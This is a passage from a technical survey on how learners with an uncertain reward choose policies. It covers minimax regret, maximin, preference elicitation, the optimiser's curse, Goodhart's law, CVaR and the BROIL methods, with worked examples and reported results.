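The result also depends on which policies are in the collection. Suppose there is a third route that earns 0 under reward 1 and 80 under reward 2. It is worse than the bottom route under both rewards, but it greatly increases the spread of values under reward 1, so normalisation shrinks the 10-point difference between the other two routes. Under minimax regret with normalised rewards, the probability of taking the top route falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. Without normalisation, adding the third route would make no difference to minimax regret.

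However, a new option that is best under some reward can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose that, after the expert's demonstration, a route opens that earns 150 under reward 1 and nothing under reward 2. The largest regret is now 50 for the top route, 60 for the bottom and 90 for the new one. A learner that must commit to one route therefore switches from the bottom to the top, even though it does not take the new route.

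### How to compute minimax regret

Minimax regret is about as easy to compute as maximin when the list of candidate rewards is short and the learner can randomise. The learner finds the best value for each reward by ordinary planning, then solves a linear program.

The largest regret is hard to find when the possible rewards fill a region. Suppose there are 50 state-action pairs and the reward for each lies somewhere between a lower and an upper bound. The largest regret occurs at a corner of this region, where every reward is at one of its bounds, but there are 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Maximin is much simpler. A policy cannot visit a state-action pair a negative number of times, so its value is lowest when every reward is at its lower bound, and the learner can just plan using those lower bounds.

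*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Regan and Boutilier approach the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an imagined adversary chooses the reward under which that policy has the most regret. Their method alternates between the two players:

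1. The learner finds the policy with the smallest largest regret over a short list of rewards. This is a linear program.
2. The adversary searches the whole set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the learner had already allowed for, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the new reward joins the list and the players go again.

In the two-route example, suppose the learner starts with the top route. The adversary picks reward 2, which gives a regret of 20. The learner now has only reward 2 on its list, so it switches to the bottom route, and the adversary picks reward 1, which gives a regret of 10. With both rewards on its list, the learner takes the top route a third of the time. The adversary cannot then raise the regret above 6.7, so the search ends.

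In every round, the learner's step gives a lower bound on the minimax regret and the adversary's step gives an upper bound. On random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank quickly at first, so a user who needs only a rough answer can stop early. The adversary's step is slower because it requires a yes-or-no choice for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster version that allows fractional choices, and its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10 per cent.

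Planners usually save time by working backwards one step at a time, but here that would let the adversary choose a different reward at each step. Suppose a path crosses grass and then gravel, and the learner knows that crossing one of them costs 10 but not which. The path costs 10 in either case. An adversary who could change the reward halfway would make it cost 20, so a detour that costs 15 would wrongly look better. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) offers a compromise for problems with uncertain costs and dynamics, in which the adversary can make a change only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute.

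A different way to save time is to limit what the adversary has to consider. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, use the fact that regret always compares the learner with a policy that is best for some reward in the set. If one can list all such policies, the adversary only has to solve a small linear program for each. On very small problems, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the earlier method, not counting the time to make the list. The length of the list depends mostly on how many numbers describe the reward, as their results for problems with 64 states show:

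| Numbers describing the reward | Average number of policies on the list | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* speeds up the search for these policies and shows that a partial list often suffices. On problems with about 10,700 such policies, its algorithm came within 1 per cent of the minimax regret after finding about 840 of them, which took 33 seconds. The earlier method had not reached that accuracy after 20 minutes.

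Minimising worst-case regret over even a finite list of candidates can be computationally hard if the learner may not randomise. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding a single unmixed policy is NP-hard when the candidates are environments that may differ in both dynamics and rewards. They also consider preparing several policies and choosing one after learning the true environment. Going from one policy to two brought the largest improvement and often reduced regret to nearly zero. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the minimax regret criterion to training environments.

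### Using regret to choose questions

Minimax regret also shows how much the learner could still gain from better information. In the two-route example, finding out which reward is true could improve the learner's average result by at most 6.7. The maximin value of 90 does not show this. A low maximin value might mean the learner knows too little, or that all the routes are poor.

Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose which questions to ask the person whose reward the learner is trying to find. Each question asks whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least b, where b is halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. To avoid asking people to judge numbers, one can instead ask them to choose between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble between a very good outcome and a very bad one. Using the same two gamble outcomes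 in every question also fixes the zero point and the scale, by assuming that the difference between those outcomes matters equally under every candidate reward.

They compare two rules for choosing the next question. The first is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. The second, which they call the current solution rule, is to ask about the state-action pair with the highest score. A pair's score is the width of its reward interval multiplied by the discounted number of times that the learner's policy or the adversary's preferred policy visits it, whichever visits it more. A pair with an interval of width 10 and 0.1 discounted visits scores 1, while a pair with an interval of width 2 and 3 discounted visits scores 6. If neither policy ever visits a pair, knowing its reward more precisely will not reduce the regret.

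Regan and Boutilier tested learners that chose their policies by either minimax regret or maximin. They used 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered every question correctly.

The learner that combined minimax regret with the current solution rule did best. On average, it needed fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward, to find a policy that it could prove optimal. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 and needed the rest to prove optimality. At the end, the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width, so most of what it could have learned about the reward function made no difference to the best policy. Asking about the widest interval instead cut the total width to 16 per cent of the original but reduced regret more slowly.

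Except at the very start, this learner even achieved higher guaranteed values than the maximin learners, although guaranteed value is what maximin optimises. This is probably because a maximin learner chooses its policy using only the lower bounds, and not the upper bounds, which show where a much better policy might lie.

The second test was a simulated computer system that divides resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The best method asked about 12 per cent of the pairs, compared with 68 per cent for a maximin learner using the same rule for choosing questions. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) extended the approach to rewards that are sums of simpler parts, and also tested it on assistive technology.

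In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier have the user choose an acceptable level of regret, and the program asks questions until the minimax regret falls below it. As the answers narrow the set of possible rewards, the program drops policies from the adversary's list that are no longer best for any remaining reward and uses the space for new ones. If the list is incomplete, the computed regret may be too low, but the paper gives a way to bound the error. For example, if the omitted policies could improve on the list by at most 2 under any reward, the computed regret is too low by at most 2, so a careful user would lower the threshold by 2.

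The simulated user made these results look better than they would with real people. A single wrong answer can remove the true reward from the set, and the learner would then prove that the wrong policy is optimal. The questions also concern the immediate reward of an action, which people easily confuse with its long-term consequences. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge they do not solve this second problem.

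A recent study with real participants addresses both difficulties, although it does not choose its questions by regret. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied how people would weigh the goals of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and better survival after transplants. Participants compared the long-run results of whole systems instead of judging individual decisions. The model allows for mistaken answers when the two options are nearly equal in value, which leaves more candidates in the set.

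Their method first uses each answer to rule out some of the possible weights. This works quickly in practice, but nobody can say in advance how many questions it will take, so a slower second phase guarantees that the method converges. Participants answered about 40 questions each. Zilberstein and colleagues then combined the answers into one objective and optimised a policy for it. Measured by that objective, the new policy achieved 95 per cent of what would have been possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy.

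## Deciding between the worst case and an average

Suppose the learner in the two-route example assigns a probability of 0.9 to Reward 1 and 0.1 to Reward 2. The top route earns 100 under Reward 1 and 70 under Reward 2, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. On average the top route earns 97, which is 7 more than the bottom route, but a maximin learner still takes the bottom route because it ignores the probabilities.

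Whether that is a mistake depends largely on where the 0.1 came from. The top route has the higher average as long as the probability of reward 2 is below one third. Someone with solid evidence for a figure near 0.1 has little reason to take the bottom route, but someone who made the figure up may have good reason to take it.

### When nobody can defend the probabilities

Wald developed maximin for statisticians who had to choose a procedure without knowing how likely the possible states of the world were. He modelled the choice as a game against nature, in which nature picks the state that is worst for the statistician. The model is useful even to someone who doesn't believe nature is hostile, because the worst-case guarantee holds whatever the true probabilities are.

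A learner with an unknown reward is often in this position. Lazzati and Metelli found that even weighting every reward equally is not neutral.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For each option, they work out the expected value under every distribution in the set, and they choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if they followed this rule for some set of distributions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as being able to rank all the options. Two are more distinctive:

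- If someone prefers one option to another, they still prefer it after mixing both options with the same sure outcome.
- If someone is indifferent between two options, they like a mixture of the two at least as much as either.

Ordinary expected utility makes the stronger requirement that mixing both options with any third option, sure or not, leaves the preference unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker requirement leaves room for hedging. Suppose one action earns 10 under reward 1 and nothing under reward 2, and another action earns the reverse. Choosing between them by a coin toss earns 5 on average under either reward. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between the two actions must also be indifferent between either action and the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker can prefer the coin toss, because its value does not depend on the unknown probabilities of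 the two rewards.

In the two-route example, the top route's expected value is 100 − 30p, where p is the probability of reward 2. If the learner thinks p lies between 0.05 and 0.25, the top route's expected value is at least 92.5, so the learner takes that route. If the learner thinks p could be as high as 0.5, that minimum falls to 85 and the learner takes the bottom route. Maximin over rewards is the extreme case in which p could be anything from 0 to 1.

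The theorem doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set, and someone who sees no value in hedging can reject the condition that permits it. So lacking a defensible prior is a reason to guard against the worst plausible probabilities, but it isn't enough by itself to justify guarding against every reward that the evidence fails to rule out.

John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to ignoring probabilities altogether. In 1975, criticising the use of maximin in John Rawls's political philosophy, he described someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. A maximin chooser takes the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

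Someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler and thinks the chance of a crash is at most one in a million would presumably fly. Harsanyi's objection is therefore much stronger against maximin over all possible outcomes than against caution about probabilities. In reward learning, the equivalent of the crash is a far-fetched reward that happens to fit the demonstrations. In a consistent set, that reward counts as much as a very likely one.

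### Losses that cannot be undone

Some mistakes are permanent, and repetition does not average out an error about the reward. If the robot takes the top route a thousand times and reward 2 is true, it earns 20 less on every trip than it could have. The average of 97 is over possible objectives, only one of which is true.

However, an expected-value learner can also be careful about permanent losses. Suppose that taking the top route commits the robot to it for good, and that the owner will reveal the true reward tomorrow. A robot that waits will get 100 if reward 1 is true and can take the bottom route for 90 if reward 2 is true. Its average reward is 99, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the reward by less than 2. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 essay, similarly recommends that AI in general preserve the ability to pursue any candidate objective while evidence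 is still coming in.

This reasoning favours caution only when the learner can expect better information later. A learner that has to act now needs another reason to be pessimistic, usually that the stakes are high and it may be underestimating them. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Both are uncertain about the reward, but the car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner has much less need for caution.

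### Why optimisers find their own errors

Suppose a learner estimates the values of several policies, with errors that are zero on average, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. That estimate will usually be too high, because a policy is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about their work, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are three equally good options, and by about two when there are 30.

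The curse is weaker when the options really do differ, though not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. They published new figures after a reader found an error in their simulation:

| Gap between the true values of three options | Average disappointment, as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
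| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The gaps and disappointments are measured in standard deviations of the error. Smith and Winkler (2007) point out in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the general pattern still holds after the correction.

Disappointment does not always mean that the learner chose badly. If every estimate is equally unreliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Choosing it can be a mistake when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

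Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If the true values are spread around m with variance s², the errors have variance e², and both are roughly normal, an estimate V becomes

m + (V − m) · s² / (s² + e²)

For the nine unreliable boxes, e² is about 66. If the chooser expected boxes to hold about 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5, the label of 60 becomes 49, so the chooser takes the accurate box. With a standard deviation of 10, it becomes 54 and the chooser takes the wrong box. The optimiser's curse therefore justifies discounting unreliable estimates, but not assuming the worst. However, the right discount depends on the prior, which a learner with an unknown reward often cannot defend.

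It also depends heavily on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose the true values of policies and the errors in their estimates are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right adjustment is then to halve every estimate, so a policy with an estimate of 10 is worth 5 on average. Now suppose that one estimate in a thousand instead has an error with a standard deviation of 100. Policies with an estimate of 5 are still worth about 2.5 on average. But an estimate of 10 is almost certainly the result of a rare large error, so policies with that estimate are worth about 0.001 on average.

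A learner that searches 10,000 policies will encounter about ten of these large errors, and the highest estimate will almost certainly be one of them. If the learner assumes that all errors are normal, it will choose that policy and do no better than picking at random. If it knows about the large errors, it will pass over the most extreme estimates and choose a policy with an estimate of about 5. Expected value works well here only if the learner knows how common large errors are. They are too rare for a small sample to reveal. However, if true values have heavier tails than errors do, the most extreme estimates are mostly real, and a cautious learner will miss the best policies.

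*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more persistent error, an objective that leaves something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can keep raising some attributes only by lowering others.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The person values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement will push each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

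The damage can be much greater if an omitted attribute can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising the incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off by any given amount if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough and if pushing the world very far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. The second condition tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute benefits people less than the last.

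The maximin solution in this model is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero, which weakens what seems a strong case for pessimism. A robot left on might raise an attribute mentioned in the objective by a tiny amount ε while lowering an omitted one by 1/ε. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". They get more useful guarantees by restricting what the robot can do. If it keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the objective values the mentioned ones as the person does, any gain on the objective is a real gain. That is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. Another option is to assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the mentioned ones. Small steps are then sure to help if the objective covers the attributes that matter most at the time, relative to the resources they use,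 but the person has to keep updating the objective as the world changes.

### Expected value with all the uncertainty included

Stuart Armstrong argues that none of this requires giving up on averages, and that using expected value can help against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimises it. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. Spending x on a variable raises it to about √x. The agent knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100.

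If the agent maximises only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, bringing them to about 14 and leaving the rest at zero. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about, it gives each unknown variable a tenth of the weight of a known one. The best split brings the known variables to about 8.2 and each of the others to about 0.8.

Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", so that they take 40 times as many resources to raise. Armstrong also changes the person's utility from the mean of the 105 variables to their minimum, to reflect the idea that losing any one important thing could ruin everything else. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that the person cares about at least one of them is about 99 per cent. The agent therefore raises all 1,005 variables, including the stiff ones, to about 0.6.

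The agent only maximises expected value, but it behaves cautiously because Armstrong has built a minimum into its utility function. His example shows that a designer can express pessimism as a belief about what people value, without changing the decision rule. The designer still has to decide how fragile those values are.

Armstrong develops the argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). A minimum over possible utility functions takes no account of how much of one good is worth giving up for another. For example, if something that may be essential has already failed, an agent that maximises the minimum would sacrifice almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong suggests that anyone with a good reason to prefer the minimum can build that reason into the average instead, by asking how bad the feared outcome is and how much they would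 give up to avoid it, then adjusting the weights or the utility functions. He admits that this argument is not fully proven, and that in practice people may go wrong by being too clever when they try to write down all their preferences.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to his earlier work, raises several difficulties. One is that an average of many slightly wrong objectives is still slightly wrong. It may hold up better under optimisation, but it can still fail. Another is that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the truth to be among the hypotheses. The essay also argues that an agent that gives the true utility function a reasonable weight may still ignore it entirely, unless that weight is above one half.

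Suppose an agent divides a budget between two goods. The true reward has a weight of 0.4 and depends only on the first good. Two wrong candidates have weights of 0.3 each and depend only on the second. If value is proportional to spending, an agent that maximises the weighted average spends everything on the second good and earns no true reward. A maximin agent splits the budget equally.

Armstrong answers in the comments that this happens only when utility is roughly linear in resources, and that the losses are limited if running short of something important greatly reduces utility. The same example supports him, since the averaging agent puts 31 per cent of the budget into the first good if value grows with the square root of spending. So whether averaging protects the true reward depends on how quickly value falls when a good runs short, and a learner that gets this wrong loses the protection.

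A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives an example where planning for the worst case is clearly right. An opponent has hidden landmines along a vehicle's possible routes, placing them where they will do the most harm. If the driver cannot predict where the mines are, they have to plan for the worst placement. Unlike this opponent, the true reward does not change in response to the learner's policy. But a strong optimiser can produce a similar effect by selecting the policies whose value it most overestimates.

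Averaging works well if the true reward is among the candidates, the probabilities of rare and terrible rewards are about right, and the candidates reflect how quickly things get worse when something important runs out. Optimising against the worst case doesn't require probabilities, but the set of candidates must exclude far-fetched ones, and their rewards must be on comparable scales. Neither approach helps if every candidate leaves out the same attribute. Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem when key variables are missing.

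### Averaging over the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the worst case and the average. The learner starts with a probability distribution over rewards, calculates a policy's value under each reward, and averages the values over the worst cases that make up a chosen fraction of the distribution. If the fraction is the whole distribution, CVaR is the ordinary average. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the lowest value that has any probability.

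Brown and colleagues write the fraction as 1 − α, so α = 0.9 means the worst tenth. In the two-route example, the top route's worst tenth consists entirely of reward 2, so its CVaR is 70, compared with 90 for the bottom route. If the learner averages over the worst fifth instead, the cases are split equally between rewards 1 and 2, and the top route's CVaR rises to 85. The top route has the higher CVaR once the fraction exceeds 30 per cent.

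An older measure, value at risk, is the value at the edge of the worst fraction rather than the average within it. It doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond that edge, which is a serious drawback for safety. If reward 2 had a probability of 0.04, the value at risk of the top route at α = 0.95 would be 100, whether the route earned 70 under reward 2 or lost a million. Finding the policy with the highest value at risk is also NP-hard.

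CVaR is easier to optimise because one can write it as a maximum over a cut-off σ:

CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − (average shortfall below σ) / (1 − α) )

The shortfall is the amount by which the policy's value falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't. For the top route with α = 0.8, the best cut-off is σ = 100. The shortfall is 30 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so it averages 3. Dividing this by 1 − α = 0.2 gives 15, and subtracting 15 from 100 gives 85, as before.

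CVaR is also a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. It equals the lowest expected value over all distributions in which no reward has more than 1 / (1 − α) times its original probability. With α = 0.8, the probability of reward 2 can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. A probability of one in a million can rise to only five in a million, which largely answers Harsanyi's objection. However, the learner needs a distribution to start from, and if that distribution gives the true reward a probability of zero, CVaR gives it no weight either.

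### BROIL and its linear program

CVaR alone can still be too cautious, because it takes no account of anything outside the worst fraction. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that thinks only about improbable disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), chooses the policy that maximises a blend:

λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

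The weight λ runs from 0, where the learner maximises CVaR, to 1, where it maximises the average. With α = 0.9, the blend for the top route is 97λ + 70(1 − λ), or 70 + 27λ. This exceeds the bottom route's 90 when λ is above 20/27, or about 0.74. Randomising between the routes would not help in this example, though the learner is indifferent at the switching point.

At that point the learner acts as if reward 2 had a probability of one third. Reward 2 has a weight of 0.1 in the average and 1 in the CVaR, so its combined weight is 0.74 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 1, or about 0.33. The two routes have the same expected value at that probability. In this case, then, choosing λ amounts to choosing how much to exaggerate the probability of the bad reward, much as one would expect from Armstrong's argument.

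BROIL needs a sample of rewards with probabilities attached. These can come from a prior, or from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which makes a reward more probable the better it explains the demonstrator's choices. The unknowns in the linear program are the policy's occupancy measure, the cut-off σ, and a shortfall z for each sampled reward. The program maximises

λ · Σ pᵢ · valueᵢ + (1 − λ) · ( σ − Σ pᵢ · zᵢ / (1 − α) )

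where pᵢ is the probability of reward i and valueᵢ is the policy's value under it. Each zᵢ must be at least zero and at least σ − valueᵢ, and the occupancy measure must satisfy the usual flow equations. Everything is linear because a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure. A laptop took about two minutes to solve a problem with 3,600 states, given the sample of rewards. The user can also replace the value with the advantage over the demonstrator, which changes what counts as a bad case.

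Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage, the learner can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the learner never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts at the second and third stages and always did at the fourth. With intermediate values of λ, it gave up a little average value and greatly improved its average over the worst 1 per cent.

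The worst 1 per cent of a sample of 2,000 reward functions contains only 20. A disastrous reward function with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from about 82 per cent of samples of this size, and a learner optimising CVaR would then take no precautions against it.

The second test was a grid of white and red cells with an exit in one corner. A single demonstration suggested that white was better than red but not by how much, and it covered only part of the grid. BROIL avoided red cells completely when it maximised CVaR of the advantage over the demonstrator. When it maximised CVaR of the value itself, it took a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the long way round crossed more of them. The policy that maximised the average also took a short cut through red.

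In the version based on advantage, BROIL had a higher average and a better tail than two earlier methods, one that guards against the worst case and one that ignores risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Brown and colleagues measured performance across the same distribution of rewards that BROIL optimises for, without choosing one reward as the true one.

### The policy-gradient version

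The linear program requires a manageable number of states and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics. Their version, PG-BROIL, improves a policy in small steps, as policy-gradient methods do:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recordings under every candidate reward.
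3. Use the scores to find the cut-off σ.
4. Make actions that scored well more probable, with extra weight on the candidates under which the policy's value is at or below σ.

The last step weights each candidate by λ times its probability, and adds (1 − λ) / (1 − α) times its probability if the candidate is in the worst fraction. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, a candidate in the worst fraction counts 11 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The method takes more computation than a standard policy gradient but needs no extra experience in the environment, which is often harder to obtain.

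In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and could cut through grey regions whose effect on its reward was unknown. The effect had a 5 per cent chance of being −500, a 5 per cent chance of −40, 20 per cent of 0, 30 per cent of +40 and 40 per cent of +50. The average is +5, so a robot that maximises average reward goes straight through. As Javed and colleagues lowered λ, the robot took longer paths and eventually avoided the grey regions almost entirely, which reduced its average return but improved its CVaR.

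The average in this test is sensitive to small changes in probability. If the probability of −500 rose from 5 to 6 per cent and the probability of +50 fell by one percentage point, the average effect would drop from +5 to −0.5. CVaR over the worst 4 per cent, which Javed and colleagues used, is −500 in both cases. Few designers could tell a 5 per cent chance from a 6 per cent chance, so it seems reasonable not to base the decision on that difference.

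More pessimism did not always improve the tail. The policy for λ = 0 did worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the average and CVaR, although in theory no policy should beat it on CVaR. With λ near zero, learning depends only on the worst few candidates, and training can become unstable. Javed and colleagues suspected that the abrupt cut-off at σ was the cause, but a smoother measure of risk gave similar results. They also found that λ made little or no difference when α was 0.8 or lower.

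They then had the learner infer its rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The table compares PG-BROIL with a method that uses the same kind of inference but maximises the average reward. In TrashBot, a robot should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey area. In Reacher, a robot arm should reach a target, and the demonstrations never entered a region that sometimes lies in the way.

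| Task and measure | Maximising the average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the best of five other methods scored 1.7. The results vary a lot between runs. The small difference at the Reacher target means little because the standard deviations there were above 60. In a further TrashBot comparison in the appendix, PG-BROIL spent 2.0 steps in the grey area instead of 0.1.

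The cautious robot collected five times as much rubbish because the demonstrations had made the average reward misleading. That reward valued staying in the safe white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so a robot could score well by doing very little. But some candidate rewards penalised time in the white area, and a robot could do well under those too only by collecting rubbish. Pessimism lowers average performance as measured by the learner's own probabilities, but it can improve performance under the true reward when those probabilities are badly wrong.

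The learner in TrashBot used 20 sampled rewards and α = 0.95. If the samples have equal weight, the worst 5 per cent is a single reward, so CVaR was the same as maximin over the sample. With λ = 0.8, the least favourable reward had a weight of 24 per cent instead of 5 per cent. This mildly pessimistic setting was the best that Javed and colleagues tried. The best setting for Boxing was λ = 0.3, and they used 0.15 for Reacher. They could identify the best settings for TrashBot and Boxing because they knew the true reward, and a learner that doesn't know it cannot choose λ that way.

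## Setting the degree of pessimism from data

A learner that doesn't know the true reward can match its pessimism to the amount of data it has. The theory for this is most complete in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and cannot try new ones. The dataset usually records the reward that followed each decision, so the learner is uncertain only because it has too few examples. A learner that infers its reward from demonstrations also has too few examples, but it faces ambiguity about the reward that more data would not remove.

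As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a learner that can experiment usually benefits from optimism. It overrates unfamiliar actions, tries them and learns their actual value. An offline learner that overrates an action cannot correct the error this way before deployment. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the estimated value of actions in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is.

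### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The simplest case is a bandit problem, a choice among options that each have their own average reward, with no states to keep track of. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.70 over 10,000 trials, and option B has averaged 0.85 over 4. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around each average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is within

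√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the average of n independent trials. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Option | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The lower-confidence-bound rule picks A, the option with the highest lower bound. If B kept averaging 0.85, the rule would switch to it after 69 trials.

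The rule matters more when there are many options. If we add 100 options that each succeed half the time and try each one four times, at least one will almost certainly succeed on all four trials. A learner that trusts plain averages will then pick an option worth 0.5 over one worth about 0.7, which is the optimiser's curse again. The pessimistic learner avoids this because, for all the bounds to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, the margin after four trials must be about 1. Even a perfect record then gives a lower bound of about zero.

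### Why only the best option's uncertainty matters

Write R(a) for the true mean of option a, b(a) for its margin and L(a) for its lower bound. Let a* be the best option and â the one the rule picks. As long as the true means lie within their margins, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, bound the loss in a few steps:

- The loss is R(a*) − R(â), which is at most R(a*) − L(â), because the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound.
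- That is at most R(a*) − L(a*), because the rule chose the option with the highest lower bound.
- That is at most 2b(a*), because the true mean can lie above the average by one margin and the lower bound lies below it by another.

The bound no longer depends on the margins of the other options. If A is the best option, the learner loses at most 0.027, however many poorly tested options are on the list. If B is best, the bound is more than 1 and guarantees nothing. But the same steps work with any option in place of a*, so even then the learner does at most 0.027 worse than A.

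In tasks with many steps, the equivalent of a well-tested option is a policy that the data cover well. Coverage can be measured by C, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 per cent of the data, C is at least 10. The error in estimating the policy's value grows roughly as √(C/n).

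A learner that picks the policy with the highest unadjusted estimate needs all-policy coverage. It might choose any policy whose value it overestimates, so its guarantee depends on the largest C of any policy. A pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage, meaning good data on one policy worth matching. Jiang and Xie consider a task in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With 20 two-way choices there are over a million paths, so in any dataset some policy has a C of at least a million. But if a tenth of the recorded episodes follow one good path, C for that path is at most 10. To get its guarantee, the first learner then needs about 100,000 times as much data as the pessimistic one.

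Recent work extends single-policy coverage to other kinds of caution. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) proves a similar result for CVaR over outcomes, though errors in the estimated distribution can affect the average over the worst tenth of outcomes ten times as much as they affect the ordinary average. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows the population to change after the data are collected, so the data must also cover the best policy in situations that could become more common.

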